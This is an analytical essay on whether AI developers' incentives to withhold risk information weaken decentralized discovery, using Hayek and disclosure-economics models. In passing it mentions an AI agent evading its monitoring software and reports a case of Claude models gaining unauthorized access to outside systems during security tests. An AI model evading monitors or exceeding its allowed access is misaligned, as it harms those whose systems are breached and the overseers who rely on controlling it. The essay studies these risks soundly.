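# How AI developers' incentives to withhold risk information affect decentralized discovery

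## Decentralized discovery and the claim about concealment

In decentralized discovery, many actors learn what works and what is dangerous by running their own trials and seeing how others' trials turned out. Markets and science both work partly this way. Some writers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should develop this way too, with many companies, researchers, users and regulators running into problems and correcting them. These decentralists prefer this approach to a single plan because they doubt that any planner could have the knowledge a good plan would need. Their opponents want a designed endgame, in which a government, a coalition or some other central body carries out a deliberate plan for the transition to advanced AI.

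One reply to the decentralists is that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, may withhold risk information. This is evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities, about incidents and near misses, or about safeguards that failed. Examples include a test in which a model plans a working cyberattack and a log of an AI agent evading the software that monitors it. Developers hold much of this evidence, and if they gain by withholding it, everyone else learns from a record that leaves out the bad results.

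### Tin, and why danger is different

The decentralist argument goes back to a dispute over whether a central board could run an economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) said that the planners had misdescribed the problem, because knowledge of resources and wants is dispersed among many people and no single person or body has all of it. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this month, for example, and an estate agent knows of an opening that will be gone next week. If one mind had all these facts, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of logic. But statistics cannot carry local knowledge like the shipper's to a central board, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek therefore wanted the person on the spot to decide. That person knows little beyond his own surroundings,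 so something has to connect his decisions to everyone else's.

Hayek's answer was the price, which he illustrated with tin. Suppose that someone finds a new use for tin, or that a source of supply disappears. Hayek thought it very significant that it does not matter which. The few people who know about the change buy more, or have less to sell, and the price goes up. Manufacturers far away see the higher price and use less tin. Some switch to substitutes, which then become scarcer, and the adjustment spreads to the substitutes for those. Tens of thousands of people end up economizing, though perhaps only a handful know why. Hayek called this a marvel, though he did not think the result perfect and noted that the mechanism works less well as prices grow rigid.

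Hayek's tin example is relevant to AI because news of the scarcity spreads without anyone reporting it. A manufacturer who finds a lucrative new use for tin may want to keep that use secret, and he can. But he cannot profit from it without buying tin, which raises the price, and everyone else can see from the price that tin is scarcer. Hayek wrote of the need for "inducements" that lead people to do the desirable thing without orders, and in the tin market the price is both the inducement and the signal.

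If a developer's testers find that a new model can walk a novice through building a weapon, the profitable course may well be to keep selling the model. To outsiders, that looks exactly like having found nothing. No market puts a price on the finding, so no price changes when the developer learns of it, and others will find out only if someone decides to report it.

Even a price would leave out most of what others need to know about a danger. Hayek admired prices for conveying so little information: a tin user can respond knowing only that tin is scarce. But a developer who hears only that something is wrong with a rival's model can do very little. To check its own model, it needs to know which capability appeared, under which test, and which safeguard failed to stop it.

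Hayek also conceded that for scientific knowledge "a body of suitably chosen experts" may be best placed to command what is known, though this shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. Later users of his argument tend to overlook this concession. Test results on an AI model look more like scientific knowledge than like the shipper's practical sense of which steamers are half-empty. Testers write them down, other testers can reproduce many of them, and a company can send them to a regulator. When outsiders lack these results, it is seldom because they couldn't be put into words.

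A knowledge problem arises when the needed knowledge is dispersed, unspoken or not yet discovered, so it would remain even if everyone involved meant well. An incentive problem arises when people who could act well, or tell what they know, gain by not doing so. It could disappear without any new discovery if people gained more by telling what they know than by staying silent. Hayek's planners face a knowledge problem, while the developer with the weapon test seems, at least at first sight, to face an incentive problem, though it is disputed how cleanly the two can be separated.

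### How decentralists expect bad news to travel

Decentralists who write about AI share Hayek's premise but disagree about how news of a failure is supposed to reach the people who could learn from it.

The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships and funds prototypes for technologists, bases its case for decentralized AI mostly on competition. Its essay *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* describes a kind of evolution in which users, developers and resources leave approaches that fail, and others copy the ones that succeed. The essay argues that running more experiments in parallel speeds up learning, and that a centralized project runs fewer of them and fails completely when it fails. It takes from John Stuart Mill the idea that open challenge exposes errors an authority would otherwise entrench, and from the philosopher Michael Polanyi the idea that people know more than they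 can tell. Prices suit such knowledge because people can share it by acting on it, without having to explain it.

This works for the shipper but works badly for the weapon test, where others need the explanation. Users can leave a failing approach only if they can see it failing, and the essay does not cover the case of a developer who sees the failure first and says nothing.

A companion essay, Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, makes the stronger claim that some knowledge does not exist until somebody tries something. Akio Morita of Sony launched the Walkman in 1979 although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Sales proved him right, which no analysis of the surveys would have done. Similarly, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that unexpected AI capabilities often come to light only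 after developers have built and deployed a system. So the decentralists are right that trials are necessary. But competitors could watch the Walkman's trial because it took place in shops. Outsiders cannot watch a developer's internal tests, and they learn of a near miss only if somebody writes it up and shares it.

The companion essay was partly a response to the view that AI could make central planning workable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI may make unspoken local knowledge explicit and process far more of it, which would make central control more feasible and often more efficient. If they are right, Hayek's case against central planning weakens, but for reasons unrelated to concealment. Even a planner who could codify local knowledge very well would still lack the test results that a company withholds.

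Cosmos Institute's third essay, *When Decentralization Fails*, moves from markets to institutions. It draws on Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation. In the arrangements that lasted, the people who used the resource also governed it and monitored one another as they worked. The essay applies this to AI by giving authority to people and institutions close to each use. Oncologists would judge AI in cancer medicine, a procurement officer could refuse systems that fall short of a professional standard, and a malpractice insurer could price risk based on whether clinicians follow professional norms.

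An insurance premium would supply something like the missing price for danger, but it can reflect only what the insurer can observe. An oncologist who notices a tool giving bad advice on a tumor still can't see what happened in the developer's test environment before release. The essay comes close to granting this limit. It accepts that thresholds for certain dangerous capabilities and the security of frontier models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) need coordination by or between states, and that no layering of institutions will end the concentration of frontier AI in a handful of labs.

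An older answer to concealment is open access to models. Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) opposed a proposal from that year for safety standards and possible licensing of frontier models. Howard feared that licensing would give only a few companies full access to the strongest models, and with it an "information asymmetry" over everyone else, including governments. He wanted security researchers, biologists and others outside the companies to be able to study the full models. That access would make a developer's silence about risks matter less, because anyone could test for them.

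Howard already asked for rules requiring developers to tell users how they built and trained their models, which he compared to nutrition labels. He also wanted anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it. Neither request would require a company to report what went wrong in its own tests. Howard had a reason to care less about those results, because he held that a model cannot cause harm until someone uses it.

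The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, go furthest toward answering the reply. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and they argue for resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm and recover. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, because it creates single points of failure and leaves deep access to the best models with a few companies' researchers. These are decentralist positions, but Narayanan and Kapoor also make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. They want transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of adverse events, and protection for whistleblowers. They note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, draws on news reports and so inherits the biases in what gets reported.

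Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples show that markets reward safety in some industries but not others. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and came out ahead, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was part of the cause. The market did not reward safety in social media. They explain the difference partly by the fact that a crash is easy to trace to the car, while the effects of recommendation algorithms on users are still unsettled. They add that consumers generally find it hard to judge a product's safety, so markets often fail here without regulation. A dangerous capability that shows up only in a laboratory test is even harder for outsiders to trace, because it has not yet caused any harm.

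In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. If so, a company cannot hide its models' capabilities for long, because outsiders can soon test an openly released model of similar strength. But those tests would not reveal the company's own incidents or which safeguard failed in them.

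### The reply in premises

*AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shows what some advocates of openness want. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The group stressed that the scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted its aim of having many companies proceed slowly "instead of racing each other in secrecy". Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Axios that companies should be open about everything except the model weights. The summary of his interview in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that data centers that train frontier models would publish their activity, including architectures, training methods and techniques for alignment (getting a model to behave as intended), while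 those serving customers would stay private. This is meant to speed up safety research and expose dangerous practices. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a commentary on the plan, gives a similar reason in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

The plan also lets several companies in several countries reach comparable capabilities. It therefore keeps many separate trials and uses an agreement between governments to make their results visible. This is much closer to decentralized discovery than the phrase "designed endgame" suggests.

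The reply to the decentralists can be put together from texts of this kind. Its premises are:

1. Separate trials teach a group only if the results, bad ones included, reach the other members.
2. Most evidence that a model is dangerous has no price, so it reaches others only if somebody reports it or outsiders find it for themselves.
3. Frontier developers usually get this evidence first and hold the most of it.
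4. Frontier developers often gain by withholding it, because it could help rivals, hurt their reputation or expose them to lawsuits.
5. Outsiders recover the missing evidence late and only in part.

These premises imply the weak version of the claim, that concealment slows decentralized discovery. The strong version, that concealment makes decentralized discovery unreliable for catastrophic risks, needs two more premises.

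6. Some failures would be so large or so hard to reverse that nobody could use them as lessons.
7. The warning signs of such failures lie largely in the evidence that developers withhold, and the failure could come before outsiders recover it.

The premise that developers know first is well supported. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law paper on how authorities could halt an AI system, makes the same observation about capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists what developers know and outsiders don't: what data went into training, what safety problems came up during development, and how models performed on internal evaluations.

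The premise about gain is less secure. *The Singapore Consensus* points out that a company or country may benefit from warning others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, because they can then help contain it. Premise 4 therefore says "often". It also leaves open whether a developer could stay silent once outsiders grew suspicious, a question for economic models of disclosure.

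Hardly anyone in the debate rejects the weak version of the claim. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in 2025, sets out what Narayanan and Kapoor agree on with their co-authors from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario of very rapid AI progress. It warns that rapid capability gains in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. It says that safety incidents and relevant evaluation results need "to flow quickly out of the companies and to the public", and it backs independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. The two groups expect very different long-term futures for AI, but both views support this position because resilience and a treaty each require early warning.

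They differ on the strong version. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, a speculative risk, meaning that further research could show whether the danger is real at all. They also expect that a system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones, so failures would surface while they were still small. But small failures warn other people only if those people hear of them, and research on whether the danger is real goes faster with the developers' own results. So a decentralist who denies premise 7 has to believe either that the important warnings will appear in public use or that reporting rules will make developers disclose the rest in time.

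Even the strong version of the claim does not establish that a designed endgame would do better. If decentralized discovery is unreliable because developers are allowed to stay silent, a law requiring many independent developers to report would address that without any plan for the endgame. A central body can also hide things. The Cosmos Institute, citing George Orwell, argues that centralized systems tend to suppress inconvenient knowledge because their authority depends on controlling it. Anyone who uses the strong version to defend a designed endgame would also need to argue that the central body would have better reasons to be candid than the companies do, or that others could check on it.

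### Five reasons the evidence may be missing

Withholding means not passing on risk information, for whatever reason, when one has it. Concealment, the subject of the complaint in the reply, is narrower. The two look the same from outside, so it helps to compare variants of one hypothetical case. Suppose a developer's staff suspect, shortly before a release, that a new model can help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen.

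In the first variant, staff test the model and confirm the suspicion, and managers conceal the result so that regulators and customers will not learn of it. Showing concealment requires evidence of that purpose, such as an instruction to staff or a false public statement, because the absence of a report does not prove it.

The managers might instead publish the result four months after the release. The delay can have a good reason, such as repeating the test or repairing the safeguard first. Until then, however, it affects other developers in the same way as concealment, and a rival could release a similar model in the third month without knowing the result.

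Partial disclosure is harder to spot. A company might report that its model passed biological safety tests but leave out the runs it failed, or how many attempts the testers made. Every sentence in the report may be true, yet it can do more damage than silence, because a reader who sees a passing result stops looking. A milder and very common form involves training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies usually limit what they say about it, which makes it harder for researchers and auditors to assess how the data affects a model's safety.

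The developer could also decline to run the test. It would then have only a suspicion to withhold, and a duty to report findings would have little effect. Here too the motive may be innocent. Tests take time and money, and *The Singapore Consensus* describes the science of evaluating frontier systems' capabilities and propensities as still nascent, so a team may honestly doubt that it would learn anything from a test.

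Finally, the staff might confirm the danger but withhold the prompts that revealed it, because those prompts would help an attacker. Such prompts are an information hazard, which is true information whose spread could cause harm. *The Singapore Consensus* sensibly distinguishes telling others that a system poses a global risk, which can benefit everyone, from sharing methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities, which may be too sensitive. The hazard justifies withholding the method but seldom justifies withholding the fact that the danger exists, and a company that uses it as an excuse to hide the danger is engaging in concealment.

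Much internal work also goes unpublished because the result seemed minor or the person who ran the test moved to another team. A company may also have reported an incident only to the authorities. *The Law of Stop* notes that California, New York and the European Union have set up reporting regimes for AI incidents but no public register. A researcher who finds no public trace of an incident therefore cannot tell whether it never happened, the developer hid it, or the developer reported it only to the government.

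## Why silence about risk can last even when outsiders are suspicious

When a developer publishes nothing about dangerous test results, outsiders can still treat the silence as a bad sign. If customers and regulators always did so, a developer might lose more by staying silent than by publishing. Economists call this unraveling, where everyone discloses because the audience assumes that silence hides the worst possible news. It is the best theoretical argument against the claim that developers gain by withholding risk information.

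Milgrom proved the result for a salesman and a buyer in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. To apply it to AI, suppose each developer has test results that show its model's safety, x, on a scale from 0 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest), with every value equally likely. Customers see only what the developer publishes, and pay according to how safe they expect the model to be.

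If no developer published anything, customers would expect every model to have average safety, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every developer above 0.5 would then gain by publishing. Once they had published, the silent developers would average 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 would gain by publishing too, which would lower the average among the rest to 0.125. Each round halves the safety customers expect of a silent developer, and after ten rounds it is below 0.001. In the end, only a developer with the worst possible results has nothing to gain from publishing them, and customers can infer those results from its silence.

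Milgrom's proof doesn't use the rounds. A developer can always publish its exact results, so it will never choose a vaguer report that makes its model look less safe than it is. Customers therefore never underrate a model's safety. But customers who reason correctly are right on average, so they could overrate some models only if they underrated others. Since they underrate none, they must judge every model correctly.

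The proof covers vague reports as well as silence. If a salesman states that his product "meets or exceeds" a standard, Milgrom's buyer may conclude that the product barely exceeds it. The buyer assumes that the seller will be as optimistic as he can be without lying, as Grossman put it in a paper with Oliver Hart, quoted in *A More General Framework to Analyze Whether Voluntary Disclosure is Insufficient* (Celik, 2014). Hotz and Xiao (2006) point out in *Strategic Information Disclosure* that if unraveling works, a law that requires disclosure is redundant.

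The argument assumes that customers know the developer has evidence, that publishing is free, and that readers can trust what the developer publishes. It also assumes that customers draw the right conclusion from silence and care enough about the danger to pay less for a dangerous model. Milgrom was open about how much he had assumed. In his model, the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know", but nobody can check that statement when a frontier developer makes it.

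### Doubt about whether there is anything to report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price but would not help competitors. One explanation, which Jung and Kwon (1988) also studied in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, is that investors cannot be sure the manager has any information. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether the manager knows nothing or knows something bad, so disclosure is only partial. A developer that never ran a test usually cannot prove it, so a developer with a bad result can pass for one with no result.

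The size of this effect follows from the equations that Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out for a general case. Suppose that a developer has evidence with probability p and otherwise knows no more than its customers do. Developers with good evidence publish it, and those with evidence below some threshold t stay silent. Customers who meet silence are then looking at a mixture. Some silent developers have no evidence, and their models average 0.5. The others have evidence below t, and their models average t/2. Weighting each group by its size, customers expect a silent developer's model to have safety

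[(1−p) × ½ + pt × t/2] / [(1−p) + pt].

A developer exactly at the threshold gets the same from publishing as from staying silent, so this expression must equal t. Rearranging gives pt² + 2(1−p)t − (1−p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √(1−p) / (1 + √(1−p)).

Because every value of x is equally likely, t is also the share of informed developers that stay silent.

| Chance that a developer has evidence | Share of informed developers that stay silent | Share of all developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that have evidence |
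|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9% | 10% | 90% |

When only half of developers have evidence, silence is so common that it proves little, and customers rate a silent developer's model at 0.41 even if its results are the worst possible. When 99% have evidence, few developers are silent, and nine out of ten of those are withholding something. Customers in this calculation reason correctly, but although they know that some silent developers are hiding bad results, they cannot tell which ones. As a result, developers that really have no evidence are rated too low, because their models average 0.5 and customers rate them at t, like every other silent developer.

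Proof that a developer ran a test makes it harder for the developer to stay silent about the result. If an auditor confirms that a developer ran a particular biological-weapons test, the developer can no longer pass for one that never ran it, even if the auditor keeps the result private. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) supports this in a much more general setting. It defines what it means for an audience to expect the sender to have more evidence, and shows that such an audience responds less favorably to every message the sender could choose.

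However, the share of informed developers who stay silent falls slowly as outsiders become surer that developers have evidence. When p is close to 1, t is roughly the square root of the remaining doubt, so a 1% doubt still lets 9% of informed developers stay silent. To get that share down to 1%, the doubt would have to fall to about one in ten thousand. The hidden results are also the worst ones, which matter most to the strong version of the claim because it is about catastrophic risks. A developer might also respond to such checks by not running the test at all.

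The amount of doubt probably depends on the kind of evidence. Customers can reasonably assume that a large developer tests a new model for well-known dangers before releasing it, so p is high for those results. But outsiders have little reason to think either that one of the company's AI agents evaded its monitoring software last month or that none did. Suspicion could therefore push a company to publish its standard test results while its near misses stay hidden.

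Proof that a developer ran tests also has to show how many it ran. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of a salesman's evidence. The salesman reports the most favorable pieces, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst piece reported. This works because the buyer knows how much evidence exists. Suppose a developer runs a test 20 times, with independent scores equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. On average, the best five scores have a mean of about 0.86, compared with 0.5 for all 20. A reader who sees only those five can correct for the selection if they know there were 20 runs, but not if they believe there were only five.

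Withholding can come to light later. Jung and Kwon pointed out that when investors learn bad news from another source, managers may respond by disclosing that things are less bad than feared, which shows that they had been withholding information. For example, in a market where half of developers have evidence, a developer whose evidence puts its model's safety at 0.3 stays silent at first because 0.3 is below the disclosure threshold of 0.41. Then outside researchers show that the model's safety is at most 0.5. Customers now expect a silent developer's model to have a safety of only 0.21, so the developer publishes its result. If the test is dated before the outside discovery, everyone can see that the developer already had the result.

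### When publishing costs something

Suppose everyone knows the developer has evidence, but publishing it costs something. Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia analyzed this case in the early 1980s. Let the cost be c, measured on the same scale as what customers pay for safety. A developer at the threshold t gets t − c by publishing and t/2, the average of everyone below the threshold, by staying silent. These are equal when t = 2c.

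If publishing costs 0.1, the least safe 20% of developers stay silent. Customers know this and expect a silent developer's model to have a safety of 0.1, which is right on average. But a developer whose model has a safety of 0.15 would be left with only 0.05 after paying to publish, so it prefers to stay silent and have customers treat its model as 0.1. The silence therefore lasts even though customers are not fooled. If publishing costs 0.5 or more, no developer publishes.

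Verrecchia (2001), in his later survey *Essays on Disclosure*, called the cost of revealing proprietary information arguably the most compelling reason for this kind of silence. An AI company could face this cost if its report on a failed safeguard also showed rivals how the model works. Smith adds that such a cost may not be a loss to society, since others may gain what the discloser loses. This matters a great deal for risk information because decentralized discovery is working as it should when a rival learns from a developer's failure, even though the developer may count it as a cost.

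A common criticism of the model, which Smith also mentions, is that it assumes disclosure costs the same for good news and bad. With risk information, the cost is probably higher for worse results, since those are the ones likely to bring lawsuits. If the cost falls linearly from 0.2 for the worst result to zero for the best, it still averages 0.1, but the threshold condition becomes t − 0.2(1 − t) = t/2, and the share of silent developers rises from 20% to about 29%.

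The model can also explain delay. Verrecchia notes that proprietary costs fade with time, which gives managers a reason to delay releasing even information that is bound to come out. If the cost drops from 0.1 to 0.05 once rivals have moved on to newer methods, developers between 0.1 and 0.2 will publish what they had withheld.

Outsiders' doubt about whether a developer has evidence of risk and the cost of publishing that evidence together keep more developers silent than either does alone. If 90% of developers have evidence and publishing costs 0.1, about 35% of those with evidence stay silent. The share would be 24% with the doubt alone and 20% with the cost alone. If 99% of developers have evidence and the cost is unchanged, the share falls to about 23%. Proof of testing can reduce the doubt, but it cannot bring the share below 20% unless the cost also falls.

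Smith suggests that disclosure costs better explain silence where managers clearly have the information. Doubt about whether managers have it fits cases such as drug trials, where outsiders do not know when results arrive. Both explanations seem to apply to frontier developers, with costs mattering more for routine tests and doubt more for incidents.

Published results must also be believable. If nobody can check them, a developer with good results cannot set itself apart, and unraveling never starts. Verrecchia writes that economists usually justify assuming honesty by pointing to lawsuits and damaged careers, and that the assumption is harder to defend for statements about the future. Outsiders could check a report that a model failed a certain test much more easily than a developer's assurance that its safeguards will hold against attackers next year. An outside audit helps, but it takes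 money and access, so it adds to the cost of publishing.

Even a developer with good results can have reason to stay silent because of how others would respond. Hotz and Xiao describe two competing firms that could disclose their products' quality for free. If customers learned that both products were good, they might see them as closer substitutes and choose on price, which would lower both firms' profits. A firm with a high-quality product may therefore prefer not to disclose its quality. Industry-wide silence about safety would thus not prove that every company had bad results.

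Philip Bond and Yao Zeng give a different reason for silence in *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Unraveling assumes that everyone agrees on which news is good, but a firm may not know whether its disclosure will reach an investor or a regulator, who could want opposite things. If the firm dislikes risk and its information is extreme, silence is safer because it narrows the gap between the best and worst reactions. Firms with middling information disclose. Bond and Zeng cite studies with a similar pattern, in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. The idea fits evidence of dangerous capabilities especially well, because a test showing that a model is excellent at breaking into computers may please an investor and alarm a regulator.

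### How people read silence

The calculations so far assume that customers have perfect judgment. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in the laboratory. In a simple game, senders had private information and chose whether to disclose it to receivers, who then had to act. The researchers also asked senders and receivers what they believed, to see whether bad decisions came from mistaken beliefs.

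Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they thought receivers would act, and on average they were right. Receivers acted in line with their own beliefs, but many were not skeptical enough about what senders had left out unless they received repeated feedback. The senders therefore stayed silent deliberately, correctly expecting at least some receivers to give them the benefit of the doubt.

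A small change to the earlier calculation shows how much such trust could matter. Suppose that every developer has evidence and publishing is free, so that all developers would disclose if every customer were fully rational. Now let a share n of customers be naive, meaning that they read nothing into silence and expect a safety of 0.5, and let the price reflect the average customer's view. Developers with a safety below n/(1 + n) then stay silent. That is the worst 17% of developers if one customer in five is naive, and the worst 33% if half are.

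Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, summarize earlier experiments in which senders had one relevant quality to reveal. Senders often withheld bad news, and receivers remained too optimistic about the undisclosed quality. Brendel's *Limits of Unraveling* reviews laboratory and field studies and finds that buyers regularly fail to see silence as a sign of poor quality, especially in more complex markets, while sellers mostly respond rationally. A frontier model is a complex product because it has many possible dangers and there are many ways to test for each.

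These experiments are probably a better guide to how the public will react than to how professionals will, because insurers and government testing institutes have staff whose job is to ask why a result is missing. Feedback is less reassuring, though. Receivers in an experiment can play again and find out how wrong they were, while people judging an AI company's silence may not learn for years, if ever, what it was hiding. With the worst dangers, they may not get another chance to judge better.

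Hotz and Xiao collect several examples from real markets that also count against complete unraveling. In the late 1990s, Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades. Sales became more sensitive to hygiene, and fewer people went to the hospital with food-borne illnesses. High-fat salad dressings lost sales after a federal law required nutrition labels. If customers had already been drawing the right conclusions from missing information, they should have learned nothing new from the grades and labels.

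Industries have fought mandatory disclosure rules. Car dealers lobbied in the 1970s against inspection and disclosure rules for used cars, and restaurants opposed the Los Angeles hygiene grades. In the example closest to AI incidents, the hospital industry in 2000 opposed mandatory reporting of fatal and other serious medical errors. Under unraveling, only the worst firms would have a reason to resist. The examples do not show which of its assumptions failed, since costs, doubt and naive customers could each have kept these firms quiet.

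However, Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news about earnings, and that models of voluntary disclosure cannot explain how often they do. Those models usually assume that managers care only about the short-term share price, but real managers may want a reputation for candor or fear a lawsuit if they wait. AI developers could have the same motives, so the proportions calculated here are not forecasts of how often they will stay silent.

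### When the danger falls on other people

Customers' suspicion pushes a developer to disclose a risk only if they care about that risk. Milgrom's buyer cares about quality because he will use the product himself, and a diner who suspects a dirty kitchen can eat elsewhere. But if a model can help someone make a pathogen, the likely victims are strangers who had no part in the sale. A software company that uses the model to write code gets the same code whether or not the model poses this risk, so it might renew its subscription even if it were certain that the developer was hiding a terrible result.

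Let w be the share of the danger that customers take into account when they decide what to pay. Publishing a good result then earns the developer w times as much as before, while the cost of publishing stays the same. The condition for the threshold becomes w(t − t/2) = c, so t = 2c/w. With a cost of 0.1, 20% of developers stay silent if customers count the whole danger, as before, and 40% if they count half of it. If customers count a fifth or less, no developer gains by publishing, including the one with the safest model.

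Customer indifference and publication costs can together keep a developer silent. If publishing were free and everyone knew that the developer had evidence, even customers who cared only slightly about risk would be enough to start the unraveling of silence. But when customers care so little, even a small publication cost can stop it.

Customers do bear part of many risks. A hospital that uses an unreliable model may harm its own patients and face lawsuits, and a bank may lose its own money. For such failures w could be high, and suspicion may discipline developers fairly well. This helps explain Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast between self-driving cars and social media, since a passenger has a personal interest in the car not crashing. Catastrophic misuse is at the other extreme, because any one customer would bear a tiny part of the harm and canceling a subscription would hardly change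 the chance of it.

Other audiences do care about harm to strangers. Milgrom meant his model to cover regulated firms as well as salesmen. A regulator that assumed the worst about any missing result could restore the pressure that customers fail to apply, but only if it had the power to refuse something the developer wants. Journalists, researchers and worried citizens may be just as suspicious, but a developer that depends on none of them can tolerate their suspicion.

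Milgrom counts a salesman's disclosure as full when nothing he leaves out would change the buyer's decision. For a customer choosing between models, a single trustworthy safety score might meet that standard. But other developers need the details of a failure to check their own models. A company could publish a failing score, lose the customers who care about it, and still withhold those details.

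## Commercial secrecy

The details that other developers need to check their own models are often details that a rival would pay for. Publishing them can therefore hurt a company even when they do not embarrass it. Under the disclosure-cost model, that is enough to keep some developers silent.

A developer that reports a dangerous capability also shows its rivals that the capability is possible. If it reports that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks without human help, competitors know such a model can be built before they spend a fortune trying. A safety method can also be a selling point. A bank may choose the model least likely to leak its records, and a method that prevents leaks attracts customers only while competitors lack it. Customers who worry about leaks may hardly think about catastrophes, but the same method sometimes helps prevent both. In those cases,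 a company that keeps the method secret to protect its sales leaves its rivals' models more dangerous than they need to be.

Incident reports show outsiders how a company works. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The assessment discloses this error, the involvement of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and a search through about 481 million transcripts for further cases. A competitor could learn something from each of these facts. Mentioning Opus 4.6 gave away very little by September 2026, when the assessment came out, but in January, when the incident involving that model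 happened, it would probably have revealed that an unreleased model existed.

An outsider looking at the dates could also easily mistake Anthropic's ignorance of the incident for secrecy. Eight months passed between the January incident and the September assessment, but Anthropic found the incident only in August, while it was collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator.

### Limits on publishing research

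In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One current researcher said they could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers, which described the design behind modern language models.

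A six-month embargo could delay a paper on a model's weaknesses until after another developer had released a comparable model, if publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate. But these accounts don't show that DeepMind applied the embargo to evidence of danger, and the word "strategic" suggests that it had commercially useful methods in mind.

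According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, as well as work on weaknesses in the models of its competitor OpenAI. Google has an obvious commercial motive to hide its own weak results. Withholding the OpenAI findings is harder to explain, since a company would normally gain if customers heard about a rival's flaws. Perhaps DeepMind wanted to keep the two companies from publicizing each other's flaws. DeepMind said its new process tells researchers early which work they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

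The evidence on OpenAI comes from a handful of people. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. An anonymous former policy researcher there said that approval to publish had come to require more steps, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. If that is general practice, it matters a great deal for decentralized discovery, because other developers most need to hear about dangers that nobody yet knows how to fix. But the remark concerned policy research, and a former member of OpenAI's technical staff said that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI until the company disbanded it, had mostly been free to publish. The same person said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally, which would help laboratories in the same city more than those on another continent.

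A senior member of Anthropic's technical staff said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. Another leading researcher there said in 2025 that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but that teams weighed how useful the research would be against the effort of writing it up. Both remarks were private, and the two unnamed employees had some reason to describe their employer favorably.

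Given this testimony, commercial considerations probably affect what at least some developers publish. Outsiders cannot tell from it how much risk information these developers withhold, because they have no list of unpublished results. Even a complete list would mix results that managers blocked with results that nobody bothered to write up.

### What self-driving car companies do with crash data

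Self-driving cars offer a better-studied parallel. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, asked why companies in that industry rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes. In 2023 they interviewed twelve employees who worked with such data at twelve different companies. The interviews lasted 50 to 90 minutes and covered how the employees managed the data, what they thought of sharing it, and what they would change.

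Sandhaus and colleagues concluded that companies' lack of incentive to share crash data mattered more than the practical obstacles usually cited, such as the volume of sensor recordings, privacy law and incompatible formats. A company's crash data reflects what it has learned about making its cars safer, including knowledge of its machine-learning models and the infrastructure behind them. Selecting and preparing the data takes so much work that even sharing it within a company led to political fights. The people they interviewed regarded safety knowledge as private property that gave their company an edge.

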